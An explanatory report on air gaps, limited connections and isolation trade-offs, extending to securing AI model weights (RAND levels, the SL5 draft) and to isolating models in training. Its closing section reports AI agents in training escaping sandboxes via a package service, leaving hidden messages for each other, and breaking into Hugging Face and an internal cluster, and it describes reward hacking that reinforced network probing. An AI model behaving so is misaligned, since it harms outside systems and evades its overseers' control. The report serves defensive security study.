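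A better solution is to renew each permission well before it runs out. If a permission lasts 14 days and the owner renews weekly, the system stops by accident only when two renewals in a row fail.

| Permission lasts | Owner renews | Average wait after a decision to revoke | Longest wait | Chance of a false stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 11% |
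| 7 days | Every 7 days | 3½ days | 7 days | 41% |
| 1 day | Every day | 12 hours | 1 day | 97% |
| 14 days | Every 7 days | 10½ days | 14 days | 0.5% |

The overlapping 14-day permission is better than the 30-day one in every column, but it requires about 40 more renewals a year. The result again depends on failures being independent. If a storm blocks the road for three weeks, both renewals will fail.

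Even the daily timer is far too slow to stop an attack that takes minutes. Owners who need a fast stop should also have a direct command, and keep the timer in case the command does not get through.

A timer can also harm the system it is meant to protect, because an attacker who blocks the renewals can stop the system without breaking into it. When the timer at a water plant runs out, the plant should probably return to manual operation, since switching off the pumps could leave a town without water. Proposals for timed licences on AI chips involve the same trade-off between stopping quickly and keeping the service reliable.

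The timer needs a clock that nobody inside can turn back and a signing key that nobody can steal. If an intruder can turn back the clock, a 30-day permission can last for years. If the people who hold the key lose it, the system will stop at the next deadline even if it is working well.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Flows it leaves open | Who outside can observe | Who outside can act | How it fails |
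|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward diode | Observation out, data out | Anyone with access to the receiving side | Nobody | Malware sends false readings or stolen files; repairs wait for local staff |
| Inward diode | Data in, commands in | Nobody | Anyone who can send through it, without seeing the result | Malware enters; failed transfers go unnoticed |
| Guard | Any of the four, in approved forms | People whom the rules allow | The same people, within fixed limits | Harmful but valid commands pass; an unfamiliar repair does not |
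| Timed connection | All four while open, none while closed | Approved engineers during a session | The same engineers | Malware waits for a session; somebody leaves the link open; nobody is available to open it |
| Two-person emergency access | Usually all four, after two people agree | The rescuers | The rescuers | Keyholders are unreachable, or one caller deceives both |
| Out-of-band management | Usually all four | Administrators | Administrators, often with full control | It fails with the main network, or an intruder takes it over |
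| Renewal timer | A narrow form of commands in | Nobody | Whoever grants permission, but only to let the system run or stop | A missed renewal stops a healthy system; an unwanted one runs until the deadline |

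## When isolation is worth its cost

The argument for putting an air gap around a system has three premises:

1. Isolation makes successful intrusions rarer.
2. The intrusions it prevents would do more harm than the slower repairs it causes.
3. No limited connection, such as a data diode or a supervised gateway, would give most of the protection and keep most of the outside help.

An air gap isn't worth having if it fails to reduce intrusions, or if slower repairs would do more harm than the intrusions it prevents. Even when an air gap would do more good than harm, the owner should choose a limited connection if that would work at least as well.

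### An invented example

Suppose a water company can either connect a pumping station to the internet or air-gap it. The figures in this example are invented and cover only the station's hours of downtime.

| | Connected | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions a year | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Hours down per intrusion | 48 | 240 |
| Ordinary faults a year | 4 | 4 |
| Hours down per fault | 2 | 12 |
| Total hours down a year | 32 | 60 |

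Isolation costs the company 28 extra hours a year and prevents 0.45 intrusions. It therefore pays only if each intrusion does further harm, such as flooding or damaged pumps, worth more than 28 ÷ 0.45, or about 62 hours of downtime. In general, isolation pays when

(*r*c − *r*i) × *H* > *D*i − *D*c

where *r* is the number of intrusions a year, *D* is the total hours down, *H* is the further harm per intrusion measured in hours of downtime, and c and i stand for connected and isolated.

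The isolated station loses 40 more hours to ordinary faults than the connected one, but 12 fewer hours to intrusions. If trained staff on site could repair a fault in five hours instead of twelve, the two stations would lose the same number of hours in total. Isolation would then be worthwhile if an intrusion did any harm beyond the lost hours, although the company would still have to pay the staff.

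Isolation can also be justified by downtime alone if the connected station suffers more than about 1.1 intrusions a year, because 1.1 × 48 + 8 is just over 60. This assumes the isolated station still has only 0.05 intrusions a year. If attackers become more active everywhere and isolation always prevents nine intrusions in ten, the threshold is about 1.7.

### Does isolation make intrusions rarer?

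Most known intrusions start in ways that an air gap would block. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, according to Britain's NCSC, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. These routes normally need a network, although an insider can misuse an account at the keyboard.

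However, these figures describe connected organisations. Attackers who cannot reach a target over a network may turn to USB drives, suppliers or employees, so an air gap would prevent fewer than 88 per cent of the incidents.

Whether an attacker would go to that trouble depends on what they want. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that attackers make economic choices, and that known flaws and slow patching still account for much of the exploitation companies see. A criminal who wants money from any water company will probably move on to one that is easier to reach, but a foreign intelligence service that wants this particular station can't switch to another target.

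Suppose a determined attacker raises the isolated station's rate from 0.05 to 0.25 intrusions a year. The station is then down for 108 hours a year, and isolation prevents only 0.25 intrusions a year. For isolation to be worthwhile, each prevented intrusion would have to do further harm equivalent to about 300 hours of downtime. An air gap is therefore less effective at the sites that states most want to attack, although an intrusion at those sites is also likely to do much more harm.

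### Does an intrusion do more harm than slow repairs?

Owners can reduce the harm from an intrusion as well as the probability of one. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) separates the two in a mathematical model of how widely a firm should deploy AI. The probability of a breach is *α*/(*α* + *d*), where *α* is how widely the firm deploys AI and *d* is its spending on security. The damage also grows with *α*, but good containment, such as access controls and separately stored data, reduces it. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage.

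An air gap mainly lowers the probability of an intrusion, so its critics can propose spending the money instead on containment, which limits the harm an intrusion does. At the pumping station, isolation is worthwhile if an intrusion does further harm equivalent to 100 hours, but not if containment halves that to 50. Containment also limits the harm from insiders and infected USB drives, which an air gap does not stop.

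This objection is good where an owner can limit the damage after an intrusion. It is weaker where an intruder needs only a few minutes of control to burst a water main or copy a secret. Some containment measures are also software, which an intruder may be able to switch off.

Owners may also undercount the harm to other people. When a pumping station stops, the company pays for overtime, but residents have to boil their water. In Choi's model, harm to outsiders widens the range of cases in which a firm should deploy less AI than it would choose to. The model is theoretical and concerns AI deployment, but the same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to connect its pumps to a network.

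Slow repairs can also hurt outsiders. A two-hour fault at a waterworks may go unnoticed because the tank still holds water, but a twelve-hour fault may empty it. Counting every hour of a fault as equally bad therefore makes isolation look better than it is for any system that can run briefly on reserves.

### Would a limited connection do?

Suppose the company also considers an outward diode, which lets the manufacturer see readings, and a gateway that staff open when a supplier needs access. These figures are also invented and assume four ordinary faults a year for every option.

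| Design | Intrusions a year | Hours per intrusion | Hours per fault | Total hours down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0.5 | 48 | 2 | 32 |
| Gateway | 0.15 | 60 | 3 | 21 |
| Outward diode | 0.05 | 200 | 6 | 34 |
| Isolated | 0.05 | 240 | 12 | 60 |

The gateway has fewer intrusions and less downtime than the open connection. Full isolation prevents only 0.1 more intrusions a year than the gateway and causes 39 more hours of downtime, so to justify isolation each intrusion would have to do further harm equivalent to 390 hours of downtime instead of 62. The diode is better than full isolation however harmful an intrusion is, unless the harm comes from data leaving the station.

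An air gap looks much better when compared with an open connection than with the best alternative. Thapa and colleagues recommend a compromise for AI tools in critical infrastructure, with narrow permissions, human approval for some actions and a way to undo changes.

Defenders of air gaps can fairly reply that attackers target gateways too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, reports that espionage groups deliberately attack routers and remote-access devices because these usually lack monitoring software. Malware called BRICKSTORM has stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. If the gateway allows 0.3 intrusions a year instead of 0.15, full isolation is worthwhile once each intrusion does further harm equivalent to 120 hours, but few owners could say which rate applies to them.

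Operators can also compromise by staying connected and disconnecting only in an emergency, but the warning may be short. One criminal group often breaks in and then passes its access to a second, which carries out the main attack. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware in advance. Staff who see a minor malware alert may have much less time to disconnect than they used to.

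### What the averages leave out

The theft of a secret is permanent, whereas a pump that stops for 48 hours can start again. Suppose the theft of a secret design would do as much harm as 20,000 hours of downtime. Isolation would be worth the 28 extra hours of downtime a year if it prevented one theft every 700 years. The same reasoning applies to the files of an advanced AI model.

Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. If 100 connected stations use the same supplier, and an attacker breaks into that supplier once every two years and reaches them all, each station still has 0.5 intrusions a year. But if the supplier has ten repair crews, and each needs 48 hours per station, the last stations are restored after 20 days and the average outage is 11 days. Average downtime rises from 32 hours a year to 140, which makes isolation clearly the better choice. A faulty update can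 have the same effect without any attacker, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI models and software could expose otherwise independent organisations to a common failure.

An attacker can also choose when to strike. The attacks on Polish energy sites came in midwinter, when a loss of heating would have done the most harm. If an intruder can wait for the worst week of the year, the owner should estimate the harm from lost hours as if they fell in that week.

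Finally, nobody knows the rates very well. The isolated station is down for 60 hours a year. If the connected station has 0.2 intrusions a year, it is down for about 18 hours, and isolation looks worse. With two intrusions a year, it is down for 104 hours, and isolation is clearly better. An owner who thinks these rates equally likely will calculate an average of about 61 hours for the connected station and see almost no difference between the two, although one is much better than the other at either rate.

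A single site's record is weak evidence of how often intrusions occur there. A station that averages 0.05 intrusions a year has a 61 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and a station with twice that rate still has a 37 per cent chance. Some intrusions may also have gone unnoticed. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days.

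### AI and the time left for patching

AI could change the comparison by making attacks more frequent or by giving owners less time to install patches. The evidence for faster attacks is much better than the evidence for more frequent ones.

Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Working out how to exploit it used to take experts weeks. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how quickly the company's AI models could do it. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built eight working exploits from 18 security patches for the Firefox browser in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. It also built eight from 21 Windows patches, for about $2,000 each.

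These were laboratory tests. The Firefox exploits worked against one component, not the whole browser, and an attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection. But the ability is not limited to one company's restricted model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, exploited Firefox vulnerabilities whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

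Records of real attacks also show exploitation getting faster, but the amounts differ widely:

- *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a database called the Zero Day Clock, in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.
- Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days in 2018 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, which means that exploitation began a week before the patch on average.
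- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of data.

Part of the fall in the Zero Day Clock is probably an artefact of the data ending in July 2026. A flaw from 2025 has had at most 18 months to be exploited, so a median of 771 days would be impossible. Much of the fall also came before AI models could write exploits well, and *Certifying Ghosts* accepts that the data do not prove AI caused it. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

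Faster exploitation weakens one of the main arguments for staying connected, which is that connected computers can be patched sooner. If attackers need a month after a patch's release to exploit the flaw it fixes, a computer that installs the patch overnight is safe from that attack, while an isolated plant that waits seven weeks is not. If they need only an hour, or attack before the patch exists, overnight patching is too slow to protect the connected computer, but the isolated plant still has some protection from its air gap.

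In June 2026, the US agency CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes, and directed federal agencies to set patching priorities partly by how exposed each system is. Agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, according to the security company Tenable. A plant that stops its pumps only every twelve weeks could not routinely meet such a deadline, so reducing its exposure may be more realistic. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the directive covers federal civilian executive branch systems, so most plants do not have to follow it.

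### Has AI raised the rate of attacks?

Counts of exploited flaws do not yet show a clear rise due to AI. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help.

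Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected large firms early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. The firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese firms without access. Mosk found no change in the number that attackers exploited relative to other large firms, but exploitation is so rare that the study could rule out only a doubling, not a moderate rise or fall. The attackers also lacked access to the model, so the result is weak evidence of what will happen when they have something comparable. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months.

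By contrast, Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws exploited in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the NCSC's chief executive warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC had not seen AI enable a new class of attack.

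None of these counts measures intrusions per site per year, which an owner needs for the downtime model. Attackers can use one flaw against one company or thousands, and they can break into a controller that has no password without exploiting any flaw.

If AI doubled intrusions at both stations in the first example, isolation would be worthwhile once each intrusion did further harm equivalent to about 18 hours, down from 62. If AI doubled them only at the connected station, because it cannot physically carry a USB drive into the isolated one, the threshold would fall to about four hours. Under these assumptions, an owner who narrowly decided against isolation a few years ago has good reason to repeat the calculation.

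### Four systems compared

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements such as temperature or pressure leave the safe range. Nobody outside the plant needs to send it commands, and trained staff are on site day and night, so isolation adds little to repair times. Designers generally make the system shut the reactor down if it loses power, and as a result many faults interrupt electricity generation without endangering safety. An intruder who stopped the system from acting could contribute to a serious accident. The case for blocking commands from outside is therefore very strong. There is much less reason to block outside monitoring, because the plant can send data out through a one-way data diode, which US nuclear guidance already accepts.

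A hospital has far more equipment and faults. With 50 faults a year instead of four, and the other figures from the first example, it would lose 488 extra hours to isolation, which would be worthwhile only if each intrusion did further harm equivalent to about 1,080 hours. Ransomware might do that much harm, but slow repairs also delay treatment, and doctors need test results and records from other organisations every day. Isolating particular equipment makes more sense. Xiao and colleagues expect medical devices to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, because many have fixed maintenance windows or software that only the manufacturer can change. A hospital could put an old scanner on a separate network that only exchanges images with one server, and keep paper procedures for when that server fails.

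Isolation is easiest to justify for a backup vault, because nobody needs it from minute to minute. If an isolated vault is unavailable for 60 hours a year and the main system fails at a random moment, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the vault will be down at the time. A connected vault is much more likely to fail at that moment, because ransomware groups also try to destroy backups, as Kutscher confirms for 2025. Mandiant recommends separate accounts and storage that nobody can alter, which provide less isolation than an air gap. For the most important copies, a disc in a locked cupboard costs little more and does not depend on the storage software working correctly.

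Spacecraft are the opposite case, because technicians cannot visit most of them. A spacecraft's radio link carries all four flows, and without it, the first fault that the onboard software cannot handle may end the mission. No plausible intrusion rate would justify cutting the link. Operators can require a digital signature on every command, but if they lose the key they may lose the spacecraft, and an attacker could also use any emergency method that works without the key if they discovered it. Operators can still air-gap the ground computers that prepare and sign the commands, because technicians can reach those computers when they fail.

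## Isolating AI systems to protect model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer can lock a backup copy in a vault, but a model is useful only while specialised chips hold its weights and people send it requests. Copies in use are therefore harder to isolate than backups.

### What a thief gains

The US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how companies could protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying for the chips, data or research. Running the stolen model costs little by comparison, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models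 process) by RAND's estimate.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, refuse dangerous ones and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy.

The developer also cannot undo the theft. Stolen weights work without contacting the developer, so it cannot disable them as it could a stolen password, and the thief can make more copies. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has the original. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It refers to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

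### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers that a system at that level should withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
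| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolate weight storage and limit its output rate in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

"Security Level 5" comes from this scale. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

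At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability, which is the opposite of break-glass access. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault. There is also no other way to retrieve a lost encryption key, so a developer that loses its only key loses every copy of the weights it protects.

Putting protection from intrusion ahead of recovery makes more sense for model weights than for a water plant. A developer that loses its weights can spend months and a great deal of money training the model again, but if a foreign state steals them, the developer can never make them secret again. The argument is weaker if people depend on the model and would suffer while it was unavailable.

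### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's top security level, SL5, into a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the standard and a roadmap among the main deliverables.

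Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of anything public, and up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one operation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) similarly names capable states and sophisticated insiders as the threats to data centres that train frontier models. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version of their work has no measures specific to that threat.

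A state might spend $1 billion on stealing a model's weights if the model could automate AI research, which is the draft's main case. Most of such a model's value would come from its use inside the laboratory, so its owner could cut it off from customers and still keep most of that value.

The draft defines two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any external network but can join several data centres and offices. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Like any private network that joins several sites, the SL5 Network does not count as air-gapped if its links run over the public internet.

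The inner boundary surrounds each Weight Enclave, a smaller network in a single building that holds the weights and the chips that use them. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, but in this report's terms they have a limited connection, because a controlled link lets requests and code in and answers out.

### How code gets into an enclave

A researcher who wants to run a program on the weights writes it outside the enclave, where it is tested and reviewed. An authorised approver then signs it digitally. The accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, check the signature and reject any program without a valid one. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave.

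Each accelerator sits in an ordinary computer, called the host. The accelerator receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, does the calculation and encrypts the result before the host can read it. An intruder who takes over the host should therefore see only encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current chips fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected part of the host's processor for some checks.

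Signatures also don't solve the whole problem, because an intruder may be able to leak data by running approved operations in an unintended order. The draft suggests that the chip could run operations only in an approved sequence, or that developers could combine operations into larger units and verify that these do not leak. It is unclear whether either approach would work for normal training and research.

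The draft also covers ways to bypass the network. Enclaves need shielded racks that reduce escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Rooms that contain the SL5 Network must be free of wireless devices and have at least two authorised people present at all times. Training data from outside stays in a separate staging area while software, and sometimes people, check it for content designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such content if it was written by a skilled attacker.

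### The cap on outbound data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. If every other defence fails and nobody notices, the thief still has to get the weights through a slow link.

The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the transfer rate. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. At 10 kilobytes a second it takes about 3 years, and by then better models will probably have replaced the stolen one. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the model's size and the attacker.

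Even a slow link of ten kilobytes a second can carry about 1,700 words of English each second, enough to keep 400 people reading continuously. AI programs that exchange long documents would fill the link much faster. To save capacity, the draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or sending out only a broad plan for a less capable model to carry out.

The three-year figure assumes that an attacker must copy every byte over a single link. If the model is still useful with each weight stored in a quarter of the space, the time falls to about nine and a half months. If the developer keeps the same model in five enclaves, an attacker who has broken into all of them can take a fifth of the compressed model from each and finish in 58 days. Developers should therefore set a single cap across all copies of a model, based on the smallest version worth stealing.

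The cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. They warn that a rival who obtained these insights could save years of work. Developers have to protect them mainly by controlling who learns them.

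### What the cap does to repairs

The limit applies to everything that leaves the enclave, including the records investigators need after an intrusion. All the sizes in the table below are invented.

| What has to leave | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm | 1 kilobyte | Almost none | 0.1 seconds |
| An error report | 10 megabytes | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
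| One day's logs | 50 gigabytes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| A copy of one server's disk | 500 gigabytes | 6 days | 19 months |
| The weights | 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3 years |
| A full backup | 20 terabytes | 33 weeks | 63 years |

People outside can still learn quickly that something is wrong, but they can't get enough data to find out why. At the slower rate, the link carries less than a gigabyte a day, so an enclave that produces 50 gigabytes of logs a day couldn't send them all. Software inside would have to select the important ones, and an intruder who controlled that software could leave out evidence of the intrusion.

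The cap does not slow incoming data, so the delay in delivering a corrected program comes from testing and signing it. If each new diagnostic program takes four hours to approve, and an engineer needs six of them to find a fault, the approvals alone take 24 hours. A developer could save much of this time by approving a set of diagnostic tools in advance and training staff inside the enclave to use them.

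The draft requires encrypted drives for transfers between enclaves when the data is too large for the link. If moving a 20-terabyte drive takes one day, the average rate is about 230 megabytes a second, or 23,000 times the slower cap. Hand-carried drives are therefore the practical way to move backups, but also the fastest way to steal the weights. The draft recommends that two people, at least one of them with the highest level of vetting, approve sensitive operations on weights. A developer should be especially strict about this during an emergency, when staff are under pressure to get data out.

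### What the draft leaves out about recovery

Thiergart and colleagues list availability as a security objective, along with confidentiality and integrity. Their draft supplements NIST's catalogue of security controls, which has one family of controls for incident response and another for contingency planning. Neither is among the ten families in the draft's table of contents.

This version of the standard covers only requirements with long lead times, such as buildings and hardware, because developers can't add these at short notice. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, a US defence department baseline. Since existing government baselines cover incident response and contingency planning, later versions will probably include both.

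The full text touches on recovery in a few places. It cites NIST's incident-handling control once, as an extra defence against data theft. It also recommends that developers keep the source code and build instructions for critical components they made themselves, so they can continue to maintain them.

A focus on long lead times is a good reason to leave out a phone list or a restoration procedure, which a developer could write in a few weeks. But some recovery needs take as long to arrange as the rest of the site. A second enclave needs its own shielded building and its own accelerators. Keeping two authorised people in the room at all times takes about ten staff, all of whom need the highest level of vetting. Outside specialists without that vetting need an escort, which takes up staff when they are busiest. A developer that plans a site around this version alone could find too late that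 it has nowhere to rebuild.

The security devices can also cause outages. An encryption device that fails closed protects the data by stopping all traffic when it breaks. If each device works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for about 9 hours a year, and a link that needs two in a row is down for about 17.5 hours. A second pair on a parallel line would reduce this to about 2 minutes if failures are independent. The draft leaves the design of such backup links as an open question. Accelerators may also erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, so a false alarm could destroy the working copy of a model.

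Other experts see recovery planning as good value. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Incident-response plans for AI came third for cost-effectiveness but not in the top ten for importance. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells AI security services. They disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations, including standards for simulated attacks, which ranked second.

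Government guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft from July, analyses threats and security gaps and offers basic recommendations.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a simpler kind of site that does only inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Such a site doesn't need researchers to change the model or a constant supply of new training data, so its designers can remove most of the features an attacker might exploit.

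RAND's design divides the site into strictly separate partitions and uses one-way data diodes. But a service that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so the NCSC's objection to paired diodes may apply. The design relies on formal verification for the protocols that carry data between partitions.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a particular property for every possible input. A test can show only that particular inputs did not leak the weights, whereas a proof could rule out any leak through the protocol. However, the proof covers only the design as described, so it might miss a radio signal from a cable or a chip that differs from its specification. Proofs are also hard to produce for large programs, which is a good reason to keep each part small, as RAND recommends. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification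 ninth in importance, just behind tamper-resistant hardware modules for storing weights.

RAND says developers can build such sites now with proven technology, although two years earlier it had said SL5 was out of reach. The new claim is narrower because these sites would not train models or support open-ended research. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the claim still needs a practical test.

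RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Fixed software gives an intruder fewer ways to introduce malware, but also makes flaws harder to fix.

RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design's stated aims are confidentiality and integrity, but emergency responders handling a flood or an epidemic also need the model to be working that day. They would need a second site or a way to manage without the model during an outage.

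### Objections about research speed

The AI laboratories have said little in public about this draft, but their staff took part in RAND's 2024 interviews. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts wanted to reduce access to weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about output caps, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. RAND does not identify who held which view, so the laboratories' position is hard to establish.

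Thiergart and colleagues reply that most research can take place outside the enclaves. In the rest of the SL5 Network, researchers and AI models can try out code that has not passed full human review, as long as it runs in confined environments. RAND similarly argues that a well-designed interface lets people use a model without being able to copy it.

This works well for researchers who only need to send the model questions, but less well for those who study how the model works internally, as some safety researchers do. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A full record of one token is then 2 megabytes, and exporting it would take 2 seconds at the faster cap and more than 3 minutes at the slower one. These researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside the enclave, with signed programs.

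Isolation also conflicts with selling access to the model. RAND notes that customers normally expect models to be online at all times, whereas the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts. A developer could keep one copy in an enclave and serve customers from another in an ordinary data centre, but a thief could steal the second copy instead. The enclave protects a model's weights only if every other copy has similar protection.

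### Training across several sites

A developer may want to train one model at several sites if no single site has enough chips or electricity. Each site works on part of the training data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results and continue from the same updated weights. The draft makes this very difficult, because each enclave has to fit in one building and enclaves cannot connect directly to each other.

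A full update to a model's weights contains about as many numbers as the weights, so a link that can carry one uncompressed update an hour could also carry the entire model out in about an hour. Compressing the updates would help only if the weights do not compress equally well.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Each site could generate many attempts between exchanges. But a training run that needed 100,000 exchanges would take 274 years at one a day. A three-month run would allow only about 90, so developers would need methods that work with so few exchanges.

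The rule could change, as Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, and for other ways to train under the restriction. Until somebody provides either, a developer that follows the draft would probably have to train each model at one very large site, where a single fire, power failure or intrusion could stop the training run.

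## Keeping AI models in training off the internet

The enclaves in the SL5 draft protect a model from theft. During 2026, after models under test broke into outside organisations, AI developers also began isolating models to protect other people's computers. In these cases the possible intruder is the model itself, inside the boundary.

### An intruder that starts inside

During reinforcement learning, a model often works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent learning to program has to run the code it writes, so the developer gives it a sandbox containing files and tools.

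An attacker outside an air gap has to get malware carried in, then wait for a USB drive to bring back the results. An AI agent in a sandbox can already run commands and sees each result immediately. Because the sandbox is software, the agent can search it for faults with the same skills it uses on its assigned task. Physically disconnecting the machine from the network leaves no connection for the agent to reach through such a fault.

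Developers also run many copies of a model at once. If a model finds a usable flaw in the sandbox in one run out of 100,000, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it will find one in a test of 1,000 runs, but it is almost certain to do so in a training programme of a million runs.

Training can increase the number of attempts to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and inspected network settings, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. An agent can attack outside systems this way without any hostility towards them, simply because they might hold the answers to its task.

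Unlike the defenders at Natanz, the developer runs the computers that generate everything the agent does, so it can read the agent's actions and stop generating new ones.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of their sandboxes had no internet access, and agents working on separate tasks were not allowed to communicate. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. By 26 May, an agent had used this service to reach the internet, and agents were also leaving each other messages on it.

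An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Staff rebuilt it and restarted their cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

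Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, 11 days after they had regained internet access and 54 days after the first recorded case. The company stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, and told Hugging Face. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

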